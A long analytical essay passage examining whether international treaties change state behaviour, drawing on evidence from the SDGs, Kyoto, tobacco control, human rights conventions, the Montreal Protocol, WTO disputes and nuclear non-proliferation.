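The United States rejected the goals in March 2025, during a debate on a minor resolution to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence. The text mentioned the SDGs, and the US representative, Edward Heartney, objected that they promoted a form of "soft global governance" at odds with American sovereignty. He added that the United States would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it. In July,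 the forum that hears the national reviews adopted its yearly declaration by 154 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel opposed.

In 2025, more than 170 of the UN's 193 members backed General Assembly resolutions that referred to sustainable development, and only two consistently opposed resolutions linked to the goals, according to IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* (2026). Formal talks on what should follow the SDGs are due to begin in 2027.

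Aid is a better measure of commitment than these votes, since a government can vote for the goals every year without changing its budget. Aid from rich countries fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest yearly drop ever recorded. The United States, which has denounced the goals, closed its main aid agency that year, but Germany, Britain and France, which all still support them, also cut their aid.

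### Why the world is missing the targets

Some of the targets were out of reach from the start. Countries would have had to cut the maternal death rate by nearly 8 per cent a year to bring it from 228 to 70 per 100,000 births in fifteen years. They had managed 2.4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015, when the MDGs were in force and health aid was growing quickly. Several other targets call for ending a problem entirely, such as hunger, which affected 8.0 per cent of people in 2015 and 7.8 per cent in 2025. Missing a target this ambitious is weak evidence of how hard governments tried.

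That explanation doesn't work for child mortality, where the target was fairly close to past trends and the problem is that progress slowed. Under Target 3.2, every country should reduce deaths before the age of five to 25 per 1,000 births. If the world average had kept falling by 3.9 per cent a year after 2015, it would have reached about 24 in 2030. Many poor countries would still have been above the limit, but far fewer than the 60 that now need faster progress to meet it.

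The pandemic and war caused part of the slowdown. The Secretary-General's *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) reports that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from nearly 14 per cent in 2015 to about 11 per cent in 2019, then jumped in 2020. It began to fall again in 2022, but more slowly than before, and is now about 10 per cent. Sub-Saharan Africa returned to its pre-pandemic level only in 2025. Even if the earlier pace had continued, the world would have missed the 2030 target of zero, with between 3 and 6 per cent of people still in extreme poverty, depending on how one extends the trend.

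Conflict does lasting damage to progress on the goals. Running a vaccination programme during a war is difficult, even if the government has committed to the goals at the UN. Fragile and conflict-affected countries have about a quarter of the world's births but half of its deaths of children under five. Chad, the Central African Republic and South Sudan come last in the SDSN's ranking.

Respondents to an SDSN survey covering 127 countries named lack of finance as the main obstacle to the goals, in rich and poor regions alike, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Why the SDG Report 2026 Is the Most Urgent Wake-Up Call* (2026). The UN estimates the funding gap in developing countries at about $4 trillion a year, many times what rich countries give in aid. Low- and middle-income countries paid a record $415 billion in interest on their foreign debts in 2024, and for the third year running they paid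 more to service debt than they received in new loans.

Poor countries need more money for health and schools. But the $4 trillion is an estimate of what they would have to invest, and it doesn't show that the investment would achieve the goals. A lack of money also doesn't explain why rich countries miss their targets. Finland comes first in the SDSN's ranking, yet it has significant problems with the goals on consumption, climate, oceans and wildlife, even though it could afford to do more on all of them.

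Penalties would probably have made little difference to most of the health and poverty targets. A vaccination programme mainly benefits the country that runs it, so a government has less to gain from free riding than it does with emissions. Most of the governments furthest behind are short of money or control over their territory, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and a fine would leave a country such as South Sudan with less to spend on midwives. Some governments do neglect their citizens by choice, but other countries have rarely been willing to punish them for it.

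Enforcement matters more where governments made promises to one another or share a resource. Governments missed target 14.4, which was to end overfishing by 2020. Target 17.11 was to double the poorest countries' share of world exports by the same year, but their share of trade in goods rose only from 0.91 per cent in 2015 to 1.13 per cent in 2024, and their share of trade in services fell. Target 17.2 repeats an old promise by many rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but as a group they gave less than half of that even before the cuts of 2025. None of these countries faced a penalty under the SDGs. If they had expected one, they might have given more, but they might also have refused to include the 0.7 per cent target in the text.

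## Do treaties in general change what states do?

Too few countries are outside the Paris Agreement for a fair comparison between members and non-members. The effects of other treaties are easier to study because those treaties gained members gradually over decades or set targets for only some countries. Outside trade and finance, the results are mostly discouraging, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

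### Fifty-three treaties on one scale

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), is the broadest attempt to combine this research. They found 224 studies, among 24,096 records searched, that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, yielding 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no clear effect on average.

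The 82 studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour. To put them on one scale, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (roughly, how far chance could have shifted it). Suppose one treaty cut pollution by 6 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points, and another cut child labour by 1 per cent, with a standard error of half a point. Both results have a Z-statistic of 2, which is about the level at which researchers stop attributing a result to chance. The average Z-statistic shows how confident one can be that treaties have effects in the intended direction, but it is a poor guide to whether those effects are large enough to matter. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the published plan for the review, had proposed a different scale,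 based on how much each outcome normally varies, which would have been a better guide to size.

"No clear effect" also doesn't mean "no effect", because an average near zero can hide a treaty that worked alongside one that failed. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, acknowledges that many of the treaties have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough, which is a more cautious claim than either paper's title.

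The review also compared four features of treaties: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than the rest. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that an enforcement mechanism had to provide for a specific sanction or consequence, delivered by a court, committee or other legal authority. Fines and expulsion from a treaty body would qualify. A treaty meets that definition if it provides for a sanction, even if nobody has ever imposed it. The Paris Agreement has transparency and oversight, but no enforcement.

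This finding deserves more caution than it usually gets. It draws on only 53 treaties, and few treaties outside trade and finance provide for sanctions, so it probably rests on a small number of agreements. It is also a correlation. If governments accept penalties mainly for promises they expect to keep anyway, treaties with penalties will have better records even if the penalties have no effect. And trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism.

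Treaties negotiated by only a few countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because negotiators at large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, so the finding is of little use for a problem that involves nearly 200.

Even the positive finding on trade is less settled than the review suggests. In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers of how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade. The estimates vary widely in size, and not all of them are positive.

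The review's strangest result linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. That could explain why the convention failed to help, but it is harder to see how signing would increase child labour. Every UN member except the United States has joined, so a fair comparison is almost impossible. The link may simply reflect other things that the countries joining at a given time had in common.

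### Do treaties change their members or attract the willing?

States tend to join treaties they already meant to follow, so members and non-members differ from the start. Anyone who simply compares the two groups will therefore credit the treaty with differences it didn't cause. Researchers call this the selection problem. A long argument over the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how much this problem can matter.

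Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a government can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary dealings with other countries, such as buying imports. Each member decides when to make this promise and can't formally take it back. In data on up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, governments that had made the promise restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for those that hadn't.

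The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so the promise does not explain the whole difference of 50 percentage points. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Because the sick take it and the healthy don't, doctors learn very little about the drug by comparing the two groups afterwards.

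In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) had already adjusted for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. She estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein then found that, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. In those years, their behaviour was already statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had signed.

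A factor that is hard to measure, such as a new government's enthusiasm for open markets, might have led countries both to drop their restrictions and to sign. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates the influence of such factors from patterns in the data. With this model, the estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

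Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied with a method called matching. For each country that signed, they looked for a non-signer that had behaved the same way over the previous four years and was similar in income, trade, democracy and other respects. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries they could use. In the year after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments.

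| Comparison | Reduction in restrictions, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| All signatories against all others, unadjusted | 50 |
| Simmons, adjusting for measured differences | up to 27 |
| Von Stein, adjusting for hidden differences as well | about 13 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 24 (range 4 to 43) |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, since the second and third are for countries about a year after they last had restrictions, and the fourth is for the year after signing. Matching also can't rule out hidden differences, though Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure a government's enthusiasm for open markets by its other policies, such as whether it let investors move money freely.

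They also found that hidden differences explained little of the drop from 27 points to 13. Von Stein had changed several things in the model at once, including how it handled the time since a country's last restrictions. With everything else unchanged, her correction for selection lowered the estimate only from 16 points to 13.

Von Stein thinks the improvement before signing shows that countries signed because they had already changed. Simmons and Hopkins think some governments changed because they planned to sign, which would make the early improvement partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this reply and pointed out that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which would be surprising if governments were worried about their reputation.

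Simmons and Hopkins make the more convincing case on whether the promise had any effect. Even the smallest estimates imply that signing cut the chance of a country returning to restrictions from 24 to 11 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a range of 4 to 43 percentage points runs from minor to very large. This was also a favourable case for a treaty, because investors notice quickly when a government blocks payments.

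### Kyoto's effect at home and abroad

Countries without Kyoto targets provide a comparison group, but the selection problem remains, because a government that expected its emissions to fall had less reason to refuse a target.

In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. To get around the selection problem, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that made a country more likely to accept a Kyoto target but had no other connection with its emissions. This was membership of the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes war crimes. Governments that like binding international agreements tended both to accept Kyoto targets and to join the court, and joining the court does not itself reduce emissions.

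Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything the country consumes. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. A country that closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from abroad cuts its own emissions without helping the climate. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on global emissions.

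That conclusion may be too harsh. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports grew so fast that rich countries would have imported more emissions with or without Kyoto. On the other hand, governments that supported the court may also have cared more about the climate, which would make the 7 per cent too high. The data also end in 2007, just before the targets began to apply.

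Later researchers compared countries that had targets with weighted averages of countries that didn't, choosing the weights so that the two had similar emissions trends before Kyoto. Nada Maamoun (2019) also found a reduction of about 7 per cent, whereas Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little evidence of any reduction among the major emitters. The countries that remained in Kyoto all complied with it, yet even the higher estimate suggests that it reduced their emissions only modestly, and perhaps didn't reduce worldwide emissions at all.

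### Cigarettes before and after a treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits its members to measures such as tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places, but it has no penalties. By 2019 it had 181 members, which left few non-members to compare them with.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, relied on timing instead. They collected figures on cigarettes smoked per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the world's consumption. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985. If the treaty worked, consumption should have fallen faster after the treaty was adopted in 2003.

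It didn't, and the result was the same when the study measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding on each country. The study also predicted each country's smoking after 2003 from its economy, politics and tobacco industry, based on how these had been related to smoking before then. Again it found no overall change, but adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more.

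One possible explanation is that tobacco companies moved their efforts to poorer countries as richer ones tightened their rules, much as Kyoto may have moved steelmaking. But the predictions depend on past relationships continuing to hold. If growing prosperity in Asia increased smoking by more than past experience suggested, the model would show the same excess.

National studies have found that taxes, warnings and smoking bans work when governments carry them out in full, so the measures themselves don't explain the disappointing result. But a third of the world's people lived in countries that had put in place none of the six measures the World Health Organization considers most important. Joining the treaty evidently didn't oblige reluctant governments to do much.

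More recently, Guillermo Paraje and colleagues (2024) used the different dates on which 171 countries ratified the convention to estimate its effect, and found that it did reduce smoking. They counted smokers rather than cigarettes, which may explain some of the disagreement, since a treaty could discourage teenagers from starting without much changing how many cigarettes heavy smokers buy.

### Human rights treaties and who can use them

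Human rights treaties are a hard test because, as with the SDGs, states can't enforce them through reciprocity. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the lawyer Oona Hathaway examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. After she accounted for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, the advantage disappeared, and for several treaties ratification was associated with a worse record than expected. She argued that governments get credit for ratifying and are seldom penalised for what they do next, so some ratify to relieve pressure for real change.

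Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that human rights treaties are enforced mostly by a country's own citizens, who cite them in court or organise around them. These citizens need some hope of success, which they lack under a firm dictatorship, and something left to win, which is less common in a stable democracy. Simmons found the clearest gains, including reductions in torture, in countries between the two. An average over all countries could easily miss these gains.

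In one of her examples, Japan passed an equal employment law in 1985 so that it could ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women, which it did a few weeks later. The law was weak at first and relied largely on employers' good will, but women's groups could build on it. A study that compared Japan before and after ratification would have counted the law as part of the situation before the treaty.

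Measurement problems may explain some of Hathaway's pessimism. Researchers usually score torture and political killings from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that the standards behind these reports have become stricter, with monitors looking harder for abuses and counting more things as abuse. A country that improved could therefore keep the same score. When Fariss adjusted for this, ratification was associated with better treatment of citizens rather than worse. The adjustment depends on his assumptions about how standards changed, and it doesn't remove the selection problem, but it casts doubt on claims that these treaties do harm, including the review's finding on children's rights, which drew partly on Amnesty's ratings.

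Hathaway and Simmons agree more than their titles suggest. Neither found that a treaty restrains a determined dictator, and most of the gains Simmons found depend on courts and campaigners that many countries don't have.

### Hard problems, slow changes and effects on outsiders

Defenders of treaties object that we should expect a poor record because governments use treaties on the hardest problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, distinguishes "benign" problems, where countries want much the same thing, from "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. It cites research that treats the ozone layer as a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Salt in rivers is a malign problem because an upstream country discharges the salt and a downstream country has to drink the water.

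This is a good reason not to rank environmental treaties against trade treaties, which exporters lobby for and governments can enforce by retaliation. But the objection doesn't explain the individual results, because researchers compared smoking after 2003 with earlier smoking, not with tariffs. A treaty can make some difference to a hard problem, and a good study should detect it. A problem's difficulty also doesn't excuse the treaty's design. Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue in *Nature* that many environmental treaties were designed for more manageable problems and now produce meetings and decisions with little effect, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

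Others reply that treaties change what people consider acceptable, which takes longer than most studies last. The review's own evidence seems to count against this. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the lead researcher explains that studies measuring a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest effects, those measuring from ratification found much smaller ones, and those measuring from entry into force found none. He and his colleagues take this to mean that negotiations and publicity matter more than legal force. But the Japanese law suggests a more mundane explanation. If governments act before a treaty binds them, a study that measures from a later date will miss part of the effect.

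The argument that treaties work slowly is strongest for human rights, where a court may first use a treaty decades after a government signed it. It is weaker for tobacco, since people can stop smoking within a few years of a tax increase and the data cover twelve years. It is also risky for agreements with deadlines, since a climate treaty that takes until 2070 to change attitudes will have missed its goal.

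A treaty can also affect countries that never joined it, so studies that compare members with non-members can miss some of its benefit. For example, ports could turn away a tanker without separate ballast tanks even if it was registered in a non-member country. The tobacco study avoids this problem. It compared the whole world with its own past, so its figures already included any benefit to non-members.

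A treaty can also look more effective than it is because of its effects on outsiders. If a factory that emits a million tonnes moves from a country with a Kyoto target to one without, emissions fall by a million tonnes in the first country and rise by a million in the second. A researcher who compares the two countries will find that the difference between their emissions has shifted by two million tonnes, although total emissions have not changed.

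## Which agreements have been enforced, and by what means?

Hoffman and his colleagues found that agreements with enforcement mechanisms had better results on average, but that doesn't show how a penalty changes a government's mind, or whether it works on a powerful government. Governments have broken the rules on the ozone layer, trade and nuclear weapons often enough to give some idea of both.

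### Trade limits and a fund for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The original text required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but the parties have tightened it repeatedly. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from some exempt uses. The parties later limited the chemicals that replaced CFCs. These are hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are mainly a problem for the climate.

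Each government reports its production, imports and exports every year. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) records that 197 parties had filed their figures for 2024 by July 2026 and that only Armenia had not.

Members also limit trade with countries that stay out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required them to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained these CFCs from non-members. A non-member could avoid the bans if it met the limits and supplied data to prove it. A member that rejects a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment, so it can't refuse stricter controls without losing trade.

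This penalty did little harm to the members imposing it, because they were giving up the chemicals anyway and their own manufacturers gained when a competitor lost its customers.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and didn't want to pay for expensive substitutes. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to cover the extra cost of switching, through a new Multilateral Fund. Donors' shares follow the scale used for the UN's budget, so each country knows what it owes, unlike under the $100 billion climate promise. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts pledges between 1991 and 2025 at $5.1 billion, of which the fund had paid out $3.9 billion. It reports that 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption were phased out, weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone. That works out very roughly to $7,600 paid out per tonne. In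 November 2026 the parties agreed on another $695 million for 2027 to 2029, though $335 million of that was left over from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Aid first and penalties last

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* sets out what happens when a country breaks the limits. Another party, the secretariat or the country itself can refer the matter to a committee of ten governments. The committee may gather information inside a country only by invitation. It looks for "an amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which decides. The possible responses, which lawyers drafted in 1991 as UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken*, range from technical and financial help through formal cautions to the suspension of rights under the treaty.

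Governments have a reason to report themselves because they are offered help before any penalty. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned the other parties that they might miss their targets. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records that the parties allowed Russia to export the chemicals to some of its former Soviet neighbours, on condition that nothing was re-exported. They also recommended international aid, which donors would pay only if Russia settled any questions about its reports with the committee. Russia broke the limits in 1996, and the parties kept the condition on aid.

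Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, according to the World Bank, and the government agreed to close the remaining plants in 2000. Grants of up to $60 million helped convert the factories that used the chemicals. The collapse of Soviet industry probably caused much of the early decline, but closing the last plants required funding and a deadline.

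The parties to the Montreal Protocol first used the most severe measure on their list only in late 2025, against North Korea. It had promised to bring its HCFCs back within the limits by 2023, but exceeded its own plan in 2021, 2023 and 2024. After three formal cautions, the other parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it. It is too early to know whether the suspension will work, and North Korea isn't a very informative test because it was already under heavy UN sanctions.

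### Tracing a banned gas

Production of CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, had officially ended by 2010, so its concentration in the air should then have fallen faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making it again.

Scientists calculate worldwide emissions of CFC-11 from measurements at 13 remote sites, but they need stations close enough to detect plumes of polluted air to identify the country responsible. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) used two such stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*. Researchers can use wind records to trace each plume back to its source. By 2019 they had traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase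 to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*.

Old foam also leaks CFC-11, so the researchers looked for signs of new production. Factories make the gas from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of both chemicals from eastern China had risen and fallen in a similar pattern. When the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, 18 companies said they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheap.

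These are the estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021):

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Worldwide | Eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Each worldwide figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, but the fall after 2018 is clear in the data from both measurement networks. China had raided factories and increased its monitoring, but said it had found only small amounts of illegal production. The other parties never formally found China in breach. China had reasons to act even without a penalty, since the evidence was public and the illegal producers were undercutting law-abiding Chinese companies.

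The recovery was incomplete. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in emissions, and nobody has identified the source of the rest. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking for decades. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) could not establish whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. But *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that China's emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, had continued to fall.

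Montzka told Science News, "I think we got lucky this time", because the monitoring stations happened to be in the right place. Large parts of the world have none nearby. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more stations, especially in the global South, but couldn't agree on arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

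The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The Antarctic hole in 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years, but CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to unusual weather and reports that recovery remains on track.

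The largest known threat to that timetable comes from emissions that could continue even if every country complied with the treaty. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6 per cent. Exempt production has grown to 2.16 million tonnes a year, so losses would come to about 78,000 tonnes a year, instead of 11,000 at the assumed rate. They estimate that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

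Sceptics argue that the penalties had little to do with the treaty's success. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes turned out to be cheaper than expected, and the same companies could sell them. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined in. So the United States was like the large country in the earlier example, which would cut its emissions without any agreement. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that when the treaty took effect, many countries had already cut CFC emissions by more than it required.

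This explains much of why rich countries acted, but it is less convincing about China and India, which had much less to gain and waited for the fund. Companies also had little reason to develop substitutes until governments were about to restrict CFCs, so the substitutes weren't simply luck. In the CFC-11 episode, some manufacturers went back to the banned chemical when it was cheaper and they thought nobody was watching. Cheap substitutes probably did more than penalties to make the treaty succeed, while the trade limits and the fund brought in countries that would otherwise have had good reasons to stay out.

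### From a complaint to retaliation

The World Trade Organization's 166 members promise to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and not to discriminate among one another's goods. The organization needs few inspectors because companies that lose sales abroad complain to their own governments.

A government that believes another has broken the rules must first try to settle the dispute through talks, usually for 60 days. It can then ask for a panel of three experts. The panel's ruling becomes binding unless the losing side appeals or every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally up to 15 months. If it doesn't comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, and arbitrators limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the winner is losing each year. The limit doesn't cover past losses, so a government can break the rules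 for several years and face no retaliation if it stops before the deadline.

Brazil's complaint about American cotton is a good example of what retaliation can achieve against a large country. Brazil argued in 2002 that US subsidies were pushing down the world price, and it won in 2004 and again on appeal in 2005. Congress removed only some of the subsidies. In 2009 arbitrators approved retaliation under a formula that allowed Brazil to impose $829 million worth for the following year. Brazil published a list of 102 American products, including cars and wheat, that would face higher tariffs, and prepared to suspend some patents and copyrights.

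In April 2010, just before the tariffs were due to begin, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The dispute ended in 2014, after Congress had changed the subsidies, with a last payment of $300 million. The threat of retaliation worked, but it took twelve years, and for several of those years the United States paid to avoid the tariffs while it kept breaking the rule.

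Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, could not threaten to shut American companies out of a large market as Brazil could. It won a case against US restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans, so it obtained permission to ignore American copyrights instead. It has never used that permission, and the United States hasn't complied with the ruling.

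Most estimates of how often the losing side in a trade dispute complies are between 80 and 90 per cent. The figure depends on whether late or partial changes count, and it excludes disputes that never reached a ruling. Countries also choose which cases to bring, so it doesn't measure how often they obey trade rules in general. But it covers promises that governments had already broken, which makes it better evidence of enforcement than high compliance with a treaty that requires little.

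### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's Appellate Body was a standing court of seven judges, at least three of whom had to hear each appeal. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the judges were inventing obligations that members had never accepted. By December 2019 only one judge was left. The court now has none, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. More than 30 appeals were waiting by 2025.

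President Bush backed down after losing a WTO appeal over steel tariffs in 2003. When panels ruled in December 2022 against the steel tariffs President Trump had imposed in 2018, the United States appealed the following month, which left the rulings without force. In 2025 it doubled the tariff on most steel to 50 per cent. It might have refused to comply anyway, since it maintains that the WTO has no right to judge measures taken for national security. But an unfinished appeal also prevents the countries that won from getting permission to retaliate. The European Union retaliated without permission in 2018, putting tariffs on American whiskey and motorcycles.

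Other countries have also used appeals to avoid complying. In 2022, Indonesia lost a case over its ban on nickel ore exports, appealed, and kept the ban. Governments brought about 24 complaints a year before 2020 and about eight a year over the next five years, presumably in part because winning now achieves less.

More than 50 members of the World Trade Organization, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, have set up a substitute for its appeals body, in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. China lost a patent dispute with the EU there in 2025. The United States has not joined. When it put tariffs on goods from almost every country that year, China, Canada and Brazil filed complaints, but American importers had more success in the US Supreme Court, which ruled in February 2026 that the president had lacked the power under domestic law to impose many of the tariffs.

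### What nuclear inspectors can check

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews an argument that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An American plan for international control had failed in the 1940s because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve the American lead.

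The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. This works well for declared material. But in 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. It is voluntary, and more than 140 countries have accepted it.

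The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't punish countries itself. If its board of 35 governments finds a country in breach, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The five countries that can veto sanctions are also the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. In 2011 the board reported Syria for building a secret reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

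### North Korea leaves and Iran stays

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Its first declaration of plutonium, in 1992, didn't match the samples that inspectors took. When they asked to see two suspicious sites, the government announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. A deal with the United States froze its reactors until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but that this hasn't prevented it in practice.

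The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. By 2017 it had banned most of the country's exports, including coal, and capped its oil imports. The sanctions seriously damaged the economy but didn't persuade the government to give up its weapons. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

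Iran remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after an opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment plant in 2002. UN sanctions began in 2006, and American and European restrictions on its oil exports followed. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

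The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Penalties give a government a reason to comply only if it can avoid them by complying, and after 2018 Iran could no longer avoid American sanctions that way.

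The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September. The voting rule worked as intended, but Russia and China declared the move void, so the sanctions depend largely on countries that already had their own. Inspectors had still not regained access to the bombed enrichment sites when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

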